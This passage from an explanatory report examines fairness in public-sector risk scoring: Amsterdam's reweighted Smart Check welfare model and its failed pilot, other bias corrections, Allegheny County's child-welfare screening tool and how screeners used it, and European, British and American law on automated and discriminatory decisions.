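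| Changing one feature and rescoring | A working model and a set of files | A feature that changes the score by itself | Proxies that would have changed along with it |
| Counterfactual and path-specific tests | A working model, files with group membership and a causal diagram | An effect of group membership that passes through other features | A wrong or disputed diagram |
| Discriminant validity | Scores, recorded outcomes and group membership | A score that predicts the group at least as well as its target | A flawed permissible outcome; groups that are much larger or smaller than half the population |

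## Attempts to repair a biased score

Once an audit has found a gap between groups, an agency can change the training data, the features, the threshold or what it does with a high score. Amsterdam changed the training data of its welfare model, Smart Check, and then tested the revised model on real applicants. The city had followed most of the usual advice on fairness, and it released enough of its results for outsiders to see how the test turned out.

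### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and passes suspicious ones to an investigator. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over this screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases, and show less bias than its staff. According to one internal document, the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

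Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of readable model. Its 15 features included an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. The labels came from 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn any bias in the investigators' judgements.

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, and dropped some features, including age, in response to its comments. The council wanted the whole project stopped, but the city continued it. In March 2022 the council had written that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

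Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results on four measures:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (equal under statistical parity) | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% |

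The false positive share, the measure the city chose, was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also measured its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals.

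### Reweighting the training data

The team expected the city to cancel the project unless it could correct the bias against migrants. It chose reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others when the computer fits the model. The standard formula, set out by Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, gives each case the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)

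The numerator is the share of such cases we would expect if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is their actual share in the data. Suppose a city has 1,000 past cases, and investigators found 60% of the 400 non-Western cases and 45% of the 600 Western ones worth investigating.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 0.85 | 204 |
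| Non-Western, nothing wrong | 160 | 1.23 | 196 |
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 1.13 | 306 |
| Western, nothing wrong | 330 | 0.89 | 294 |

After weighting, the rate is 51% in both groups. Nationality no longer predicts the label, so using a feature as a proxy for nationality doesn't improve the predictions. In the imaginary city with 1,000 claimants, the same procedure would give migrants and non-migrants a violation rate of 18% each, and the weight on language would fall to zero. Amsterdam raised and lowered its weights in the same directions as in the table.

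In testing, this made the false positive share almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as expected when base rates differ. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

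#### Who pays for reweighting

The formula makes the groups' recorded rates equal whether or not the difference between them was real. If investigators had been too harsh on non-Western applicants, reweighting corrects for that. If these applicants really made more mistakes on their forms, the model will underestimate their risk and overestimate everyone else's. Amsterdam had no independent record of mistakes, so it could not tell which was the case.

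Ionescu and colleagues simulated populations in which disease rates really differ between groups. In one simulation, a minority made up 20% of the population and had a disease rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. Reweighting raised the share of the minority's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the harm.

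Reweighting reduces accuracy more for small groups because it pulls each group's estimated risk towards the overall average, which is closest to the largest group's rate. A missed case in medicine can leave a patient without treatment, but in welfare fraud detection it means that someone escapes an investigation. Reweighting a fraud score therefore benefits the group with the higher recorded rate, while the other group gets more of the wrongful checks.

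### The live pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June through August, while the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists April through July.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

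Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The council agreed in April 2024, according to the project's page on openresearch.amsterdam. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The register marks Smart Check as out of use, but its entry still describes the model as better than staff at choosing cases and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

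### Why the correction may have failed

Investigations probably rose because more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. If these shares were exactly 50% and 7%, a score of 0.56, the city's threshold, would correspond to a 56% chance that a case was worth investigating in the training data, but only about a 9% chance among live applicants. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This calculation assumes that each feature was as informative in the pilot as in training and that caseworkers flagged the right number of people. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

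The same shift does not explain the reversal on nationality. In the first model's results, 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants were worth investigating. A model that wrongly flags 15% of all applicants in each group would therefore be flagging about 38% of the non-Dutch applicants not worth investigating and 28% of the Dutch ones. If those rates stay the same but only 7% of each group is worth investigating, the model wrongly flags 35% of all non-Dutch applicants and 26% of all Dutch ones. So a fall in the base rate would have brought back the original bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the pilot found bias against Dutch applicants.

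Reweighting may have overcorrected. Ionescu and colleagues found that, with one type of model, a decision tree, reweighting turned a negligible gap into a 4.3-point gap in the other direction. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that fairness corrections are less predictable when the model is not given the protected characteristic, which was the case in Amsterdam. But the city had reweighted only by nationality, and the gap between men and women reversed too. Overcorrection could explain both reversals only if sex and nationality were linked in the data.

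The applicants may also have changed. The city had tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and people who applied in the summer of 2023 may have had different incomes or households. The labels may have differed too. In the earlier test, experts rechecked flagged applications with no consequences for anyone, but the checks in the pilot did have consequences. If investigators were quicker to find fault with men and non-Dutch applicants, fewer flags on those groups would have counted as mistakes. That might also explain why the pilot's bias resembled the caseworkers'.

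Some of the difference may be chance. If the pilot had 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean that 80 men and 98 women were wrongly flagged, which could easily happen by chance. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the numbers would be 160 and 195, and chance would be a less convincing explanation.

The evidence can't separate these causes. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the model's biases with the caseworkers' on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center, however, describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Privacy law also prevented the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. When the city reran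 its own analysis, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data.

### Removing or adjusting a proxy

Dropping a proxy takes little effort and is easy to explain, but other features can act as proxies in its place, and the model loses any legitimate information the feature carried. Someone also has to decide which features to drop. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent commission's advice on Rotterdam's features. The commission advised dropping postcode, low literacy, number of children and caseworkers' impressions of someone's assertiveness, but keeping age, missed appointments and the number of reminders a person needed. These choices are reasonable, though people can miss appointments because they work night shifts as well as through carelessness.

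Nirek Sharma proposes adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* gives the example of length of credit history, which helps to predict repayment but also reveals age. A lender could cap it, so that the longest histories no longer identify older people. Sharma's method generalises this by adding a correction to each person's value, calculated from that person's other features. A computer chooses the corrections to minimise

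M² + λ × (average squared correction)

where M approximates the protected group's largest share in any region of the feature's range, and λ sets how heavily to penalise big corrections. The developer needs to know people's groups while fitting the corrections but not when scoring new cases.

On simulated data, every feature that had failed Sharma's proxy test passed it after adjustment. When the feature was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept between 68% and 90% of the accuracy that deleting it would have lost. In the Californian income data, the group made up 29% of the least educated people before adjustment. The adjustments reduced its largest share in any region to between 14% and 24%, while keeping about half to nine-tenths of the feature's benefit. Adding random noise to the feature also hid the group, but reducing the share that far removed nearly all of the benefit.

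The benefit was small, since deleting education reduced the model's score only from 0.896 to 0.887 on the usual scale from 0.5 to 1. An agency might reasonably accept that loss of accuracy rather than explain to two claimants with the same schooling why the model used different values for them. Several adjusted features together could also still reveal a person's group. The experiments measured how much each feature revealed but did not test whether the gaps in decisions became smaller.

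### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Many models can be about equally accurate while making their mistakes on different people. A less discriminatory alternative is a model that meets the same need with smaller gaps between groups, and American lenders search for such models. One technique, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict people's group from the first model's output and penalises the first when the prediction is correct. A simpler approach is to fit many versions with different features and settings, then compare their accuracy and gaps. Changing the target that a healthcare model predicts, as Obermeyer's team did, can reduce the gaps more than either method.

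CNAF could have done a small search of this kind when it chose between three cut-offs for the age of children. It kept the one with the strongest correlation, but it could also have compared how each cut-off affected lone parents, and perhaps accepted a slightly weaker correlation for a smaller gap.

Finding a good alternative, if one exists, mainly requires a search and the group data needed to compare models. When groups really differ in risk, closing the gap may reduce accuracy. Some argue that a lender may then reject the alternative because it fails the "business objective". The lender defines that objective, so it partly controls how much fairness it must accept.

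If an agency compares 200 models on the same test data, the one with the smallest gap probably got that result partly by chance, and comparing more models increases this risk. The agency needs to check the chosen model on a fresh sample, and Amsterdam's experience suggests that the sample should come from current applicants.

### Separate thresholds for each group

An agency can keep the model unchanged and set a different threshold for each group. This lets it directly control the measure it wants to equalise, whereas reweighting pushes towards equal flag rates and affects other measures only indirectly. Ionescu and colleagues suggest group thresholds as an alternative but did not test them.

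To equalise the false positive share this way, Amsterdam would have had to raise the threshold for non-Dutch applicants until it wrongly flagged 40 fewer people per 1,000. If a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that an application was worth investigating, the city would also have lost at least 51 correct flags per 1,000 people.

Setting different thresholds by nationality would also have required an explanation to Dutch applicants. A Dutch applicant with a score of 0.60 might be investigated when a non-Dutch applicant with the same score would not, which looks like direct discrimination by nationality. Reweighting also uses nationality, but only during training, so no individual can point to the difference. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far quantitative methods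 match the legal test for discrimination.

### Selecting people at random

Random selection cannot favour any group, and nobody has to wonder what made them look suspicious, but inspectors find fewer breaches. By Rotterdam's own figures, 1,000 random checks on welfare recipients would have found about 210 breaches, compared with perhaps 315 if the model had picked the people. The drop would be larger for the British advances model, whose referrals beat random selection by a wider margin.

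Even a lottery does not equalise every measure. If the imaginary city checked 10% of people at random, 7% of migrants and 8.5% of non-migrants would face a needless check, because a larger share of non-migrants have clean files.

The commission on Rotterdam's features recommends combining random samples with other ways of choosing people, to avoid tunnel vision and feedback loops. Random checks also produce labels free from selection bias, which helps an agency check whether its model still works. If Amsterdam had reserved some of its investigations for randomly chosen applicants, it could have estimated the current base rate and adjusted its threshold.

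A ranking can also include a lottery. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) analyses a system that serves whole risk categories in order and holds a lottery in the category where the budget runs out. Suppose an agency uses this system to decide whom to check in two groups of 100 people, and the high-risk category contains 30 people from the first group and 10 from the second. With 120 checks, the agency checks everyone at high risk and half of the others, which amounts to 65% of the first group and 55% of the second. With only 40 checks, it checks 30% and 10%. The ratio between the two groups' rates rises from about 1.2 to 3, although nobody's score has changed.

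Moon and Guha show that this ratio can grow without limit as resources shrink. If each category instead gets a fixed share of the checks, a smaller budget reduces everyone's chance in proportion and the ratio stays the same. But some checks then go to low-risk people while high-risk files wait.

### Using the score to offer help

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what follows it. If a high score leads to a phone call offering help to correct the form, someone whose form has no errors loses a few minutes. El Aazani and colleagues report that the commission would allow more profiling to offer help than to carry out strict checks, because finding groups that need help is different from suspecting them. The commission suggests treating errors first as a failure of the system, training staff in service, and perhaps paying people a small reward for cooperating. It also warns that a friendlier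 letter is not enough if the procedure stays the same.

Helping people takes staff time, and an agency that forgives mistakes recovers less money. The law can also be an obstacle. Amsterdam told reporters that the national system "obliges municipalities to punish". The City of Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the council from 2024, says the city wants to treat a benefit application as a request for help and give each staff member fewer cases.

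Who gains from reweighting also depends on what the score is used for. In a punitive system, reweighting would spare the group with the higher recorded rate some investigations, but it could harm the same group when a flag brings help.

### What officials and critics concluded

Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. That would have made technical sense, since at least the threshold could be fixed. But further testing would have exposed more applicants to needless investigations, and the city could not rule out discrimination. Groot Wassink said he would have struggled to justify a pilot with so much bias. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on the project, later said that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again, and that starting with such a complicated system had perhaps been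 a mistake.

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had objected before the pilot, warning that reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off and that such biases would be hard to detect. The extra disadvantage for parents suggests that he was right to worry about groups the city had not corrected for. His main objection is that he doubts a city should judge people by other people's past behaviour, which would apply even to a model with no measurable gaps between groups. He asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

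Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, thought all the protocols had obscured political questions, such as what kind of profiling is justified. The city council had learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said her group had distrusted the project from the beginning. Better safeguards might not have won the group over. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, on a study of benefit recipients' views of such systems, reports that a right of appeal increased their trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of AI.

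Loek Berkers, a data scientist who helped build Smart Check, criticised the city's return to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Pulitzer Center quotes him as calling this "a bit like no decision". The criticism is fair, although the city lost little by stopping a model that was no more accurate than its staff. The draft council letter lists three safeguards for the human process: a second official checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city does not record applicants' religion or origin. Without a record of origin, it is harder to tell whether the other two safeguards work. Amsterdam has also promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

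## Human review and legal safeguards

Organizations that use risk scores usually answer critics by saying that a person makes the final decision. DWP says this about the model it is testing on existing benefit claims, and UnitedHealth says it about nH Predict. The claim also matters legally because some of the main European safeguards apply only when no person is meaningfully involved. The best evidence on how much protection human review provides comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, home to Pittsburgh, where outside researchers have been allowed to study the county's child-protection score for years.

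### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Since August 2016, Allegheny County has scored reports of possible child neglect to help its call screeners decide which families to investigate. It does not score reports of abuse or severe neglect, because state law requires the county to investigate all of them. A screener takes the call, gathers the family's records, makes a recommendation and runs the scoring tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. A supervisor then decides whether to investigate. The county makes more than 80 of these decisions a day.

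The first version of the tool predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years and whether someone would report the family again. In late 2018 the developers dropped the second target. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that repeated calls can come from a custody dispute, and that Black children are more over-represented in reports than at any later stage. Since then, the tool has predicted whether a court will order a child's removal from home within two years.

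Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", but the tool predicts removal from home, a proxy that also depends on what investigators notice and what judges decide. The labels were also selective, because the developers had 82,211 records of reported children but trained and tested the second version only on the 45,801 whose families the county had investigated.

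To check that the score measured more than the agency's own behaviour, Vaithianathan and colleagues compared it with hospital records. After a high-risk report, a child's odds of a hospital visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times those of other reported children. The ratio was 1.23 for Black children and 1.60 for other children, so a high score was a weaker predictor of these injuries for Black children. The developers also looked at cancer, which abuse does not cause, and concluded that the tool identified only children at risk of abuse-related injuries. However, the ratio for cancer was 1.68 among children who were not Black. That estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that the score may partly reflect how much contact a family has with hospitals.

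#### Records from public services

The tool draws on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, birth and behavioural health records. The first version also used records of welfare benefits. WITF's *Computer program aimed at predicting child abuse debated* (2021) quotes the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who objects that these data leave out parents who pay for private drug treatment or counselling. If two mothers each see a therapist but only one uses a public clinic, the county has a record only of that mother.

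In its *Ethical Analysis* (2017), Allegheny County DHS replied to privacy concerns by pointing out that screeners could already see everything the tool uses. This is a fair answer about privacy, but it doesn't address Eubanks's objection, because a model can give extra weight to a record that a screener would have ignored. The tool's second version dropped the benefits data, but only because the format had changed.

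An audit of the version in use in 2021, ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, counted how many of the households in the county's data had each kind of record:

| Record for at least one person | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Ever in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Ever on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Ever eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

Families cannot change a feature that records whether something has "ever" happened. A night a parent once spent in jail still counts, even if no conviction followed. These features also added little to the model's accuracy. When the ACLU retrained it without juvenile probation records, accuracy fell from 0.739 to 0.737, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

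Another design choice widened the racial gap. The tool scores each child separately, but the whole family gets the highest score. The county labels a family "high risk" when any child scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16. In the ACLU's example, the screener sees this label on a report about a five-year-old who scores 5, because a 15-year-old sibling scores 18. This policy would have labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of others high risk. Household size did not explain the difference.

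#### Disability

Some versions of the child welfare tool have used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, or payments from a federal programme for disabled people. In *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare*, Ho and Burke (2023) reported for the Associated Press that several people had filed civil rights complaints and that the US Justice Department was examining the tool. The department declined to comment.

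The ACLU found pairs of people who were identical in every feature except whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health record. Those linked to such a record scored up to three points higher. Three points can move a family from 15, a score the screener may weigh freely, to 18, which triggers an investigation by default. Removing the behavioural health features would again have barely reduced accuracy.

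The county told Ho and Burke that the data help to predict removals and that parents with disabilities may need extra support. A need for support is a good reason to offer help, but a weaker reason to start an investigation that could end in the loss of a child. Traci LaLiberte, a researcher on disability and child welfare, has found that the child welfare system affects disabled parents disproportionately. If agencies remove disabled parents' children too readily, a disability record will predict removal because of that practice.

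#### What the screeners did

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the county's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. They found that the policy would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children, while the actual gap was 9. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations:

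| Share of reported children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, 2016–18 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners with the score, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Screeners before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

Screeners clearly did not just follow the score, but the last row suggests a more modest reading than the original paper's title. The screeners kept the gap about where it had been before the county bought the tool, so they prevented a new disparity but left most of the old one.

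The score alone was right more often than the screeners by 4.5 points in the first analysis, but less often by 2 points in the corrected one. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell from these data which was more accurate. A decision counted as right if a later removal or a new report matched it, but the decision itself affects both.

Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 staff to find out how screeners reduced the gap. In one case, a judge had asked the county to look into a family after a child's juvenile probation hearing. The family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to close the report, reasoning that an investigation would achieve nothing because the child was already in custody. In another case, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool labelled the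 family low risk, but the screener planned to override it because the allegation was serious.

Nine of the 13 caseworkers interviewed said that the tool overestimated the risk for families with long records of using public services and underestimated it for those without. Correcting for that would shrink the racial gap even if caseworkers ignored race, because Black families have more such records on average. Five caseworkers said they did consider race, to compensate for people who report Black families too readily. These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place in 2021, three years after the decisions in the data, when caseworkers were using a newer version of the tool.

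#### The county's reply

WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* reports that officials called the Carnegie Mellon team's research "hypothetical" because staff can always override the tool. The score-only policy is hypothetical, since the county has never used it, but the county has moved some way towards it. Since the second version of the tool, a high-risk label has set the default to "investigate", and a supervisor who disagrees must give written reasons. A low-risk label now sets the default to not investigating.

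The fullest reply is Allegheny County DHS's *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024), which argues that the tool has reduced racial disparities. It relies mainly on *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022), which compared scored reports with reports the tool did not affect, before and after the tool was introduced. The study estimated that the racial gap in investigations fell from 10.6 points to 1.8 among families with the highest scores. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, though the county also cites an independent evaluation that found a smaller reduction.

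Both sets of findings can be correct, because Cheng's team examined what would happen if the score were used without human judgement, while the county examined whether people did better with the score than without it. The county's most impressive figure also compares only families with similar scores, and treating those families equally does not help any whose scores are too high. If supervisors investigated every family labelled high risk, the gap among those families would be zero, but the label would still lead to investigations of 33% of Black households and 20% of others.

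Families cannot contest the score because the county does not let them or their lawyers see it. Investigators don't see it either, which should stop it from influencing their findings.

### When people follow a score and when they don't

During the first year or so of Allegheny's tool, a software fault caused it to show screeners some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined these cases, and the county reports that the screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the wrong ones they were shown. The study also found no sign that screeners overrode the tool more readily for one race than another.

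Other officials have deferred to the system far more often. In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Their reasons included lack of time and fear of their supervisors. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score how much danger a woman faces from a violent partner. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that officers accepted its score about 95% of the time, and that in a review of 98 killings, the system had rated 55 of the women as low or negligible risk.

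A clerk who changes fewer than 1% of categories provides little check on a crude three-way classification. However, high agreement alone does not prove over-reliance, since an official may agree with a score because it is right. The 55 deaths are not conclusive either, because even an accurate system will give low scores to some people who later come to harm.

Overrides can also introduce bias. Cheng and colleagues describe research by Alex Albright on bail hearings in which judges saw a risk score and a recommendation. The judges' overrides made bail decisions more racially unequal than the recommendations were, and more unequal than decisions had been before the score was introduced. A Black defendant benefited less from a recommendation of release without bail if the judge was more likely to override it.

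Child welfare staff elsewhere seem to treat scores much as Allegheny's do. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they rarely changed their decision, saying that the score put too much weight on the past or lacked context. This limits both the harm from bad scores and the benefit from accurate ones. More encouragingly, *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, estimated that access to a tool reduced investigations of Black children by 13 percentage points, although the estimate was imprecise.

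Allegheny's screeners had advantages that many officials lack. They had the caller's account as well as the database, formed a view before running the tool, and could discuss hard cases with colleagues. A Dutch official who received a childcare benefit file with a high score and no explanation had much less information. Even in Allegheny, staff told researchers that they did not know how the tool weighted its data, and some felt pressure to agree with it.

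An agency can test its reviewers by inserting a few deliberately wrong scores and seeing who notices, as long as someone corrects the files before they affect a family. *Humans in the Loop* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, says the most effective way to limit harm is to ask first whether an algorithm is appropriate at all.

### Automated decisions in European law

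The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that authorise the decision with safeguards. When the exception is a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human review it. A separate directive sets similar limits for the police.

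An agency could try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding an official who approves whatever the computer suggests. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no remedy, because SCHUFA would have denied making the decision and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

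This reasoning could apply to public agencies, which explains the warning from CNAF's ethics committee about scores that determine the outcome. In Allegheny, under the tool's first version, supervisors rejected the default for only 21% of children with a mandatory-investigation label. A European court might well find that supervisors drew strongly on the score for the other 79%. The court would also have to decide whether an investigation affects a family significantly enough, which is easier to argue for a child-protection inquiry than for a request for a payslip.

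In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A formula alone would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to a court or regulator, which would weigh its interests against hers. Under this approach, the experts' dispute with Idaho's Medicaid programme over its secret formula would have started with disclosure to a judge.

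This kind of explanation helps someone correct an error but reveals little about discrimination. A migrant in the imaginary city could learn that she would not have been investigated if her language score had been better, but she still would not know how much more common weak scores are among migrants.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates systems according to their use. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

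| Use | Treatment | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
| Deciding who is eligible for public benefits or healthcare; emergency patient triage | High risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Police assessment of a person's risk of offending that also uses other evidence | High risk | 2 December 2027 |
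| AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment | High risk | 2 August 2028 |

The Act will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Organisations that use these systems must assign trained staff, who should know that people tend to trust computers too much. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and register the system, although police entries will not be public. People will have a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. The Act also allows developers, under strict conditions, to process data on ethnicity or health to find and correct bias, which could make many of the tests in earlier sections easier to run.

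The EU AI Act has several gaps. Software that forecasts crime by place, as PredPol did, generally falls outside both the ban and the high-risk list because it does not assess individuals. It is unclear whether the list covers a welfare score that only selects people for checks, since it refers to deciding eligibility and to reducing or reclaiming benefits. Public bodies have until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. The Act also sets no limit on disparities between groups, so an agency could complete all the paperwork and still flag migrants twice as often as everyone else.

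### Proving and excusing indirect discrimination

Under European non-discrimination law, a claimant has to show that a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The organisation must then prove that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. EU law applies this test to race and ethnic origin in social security and healthcare, but the directive on age, disability and religion covers only work. National laws and the European Convention on Human Rights cover some of what EU law leaves out.

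The claimant's first step is often the hardest. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank that refuses loans through its website. A rejected customer cannot see how many women the bank has refused, and the bank may never have checked. The French groups in the case before the Conseil d'État had an unusual advantage because CNAF had studied its own highest scores.

The organisation can cite any legitimate aim in its defence, and preventing fraud or protecting children will nearly always count as one. The dispute is then about whether the model is necessary to achieve that aim. Suppose a model finds 300 overpayments in 1,000 checks and wrongly flags twice as many lone parents as other people. If another model finds 295 with almost no gap between the groups, the agency will struggle to call the first one necessary. If the best alternative finds only 200, the agency has a much better case,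 and a court may excuse the disparity. A claimant who has never seen the model can rarely supply an alternative. In the Dutch SyRI case, the court avoided this problem by relying on the right to private life and holding the government's secrecy against it.

### The UK

Britain's Equality Act prohibits indirect discrimination in similar terms and adds a public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data secret, but the court said this did not relieve the police of their duty.

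That precedent matters for DWP, which had no usable data on race when it assessed its advances model. But the duty is about process, so an agency that properly investigates a disparity and decides to accept it may still comply.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British version of the GDPR rule. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make most significant decisions by computer alone if they tell people and let them comment, contest the decision and get human intervention. The Act defines an automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which should exclude rubber-stamping. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health.

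This distinction gives agencies an incentive to delete the ethnicity field. A model that uses ethnicity falls under the strict rule, but one that uses language and district instead may fall under the looser rule, even though it recovers most of the same information. A claimant could argue that using these proxies amounts to processing ethnic data, but would first need to know about them. The government argues that the change removes obstacles to useful automation while keeping a right to human review. That may not reassure people who claim benefits. In the British survey that the Max Planck Society describes, many participants preferred human caseworkers even if AI was equally fast and accurate.

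### The United States

A federal health rule issued in 2024 comes closest to regulating biased scores in American medicine. Since May 2025, hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their patient care decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool.

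The rule would cover the old kidney formulas, which multiplied Black patients' results. The duty to look for tools would not clearly cover race in the cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because that model left race out. The model did use age and sex, so a hospital might still have had to examine it, but for age or sex bias rather than racial bias. The rule's general ban on discrimination still applies to proxies, but it can help only after someone discovers the problem.

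Outside health, the federal government has largely given up disparate impact, the legal theory best suited to challenging proxies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop prioritising disparate-impact enforcement. He argued that such liability presumes any difference in outcomes is discrimination, and so pushes organisations to take race into account to protect themselves. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal money, including many police forces and welfare agencies. It reasoned that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination.

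The concern about racial balancing has some basis, because setting a separate threshold for each race would treat people differently by race, but choosing a better prediction target or dropping a feature that adds little accuracy would not.

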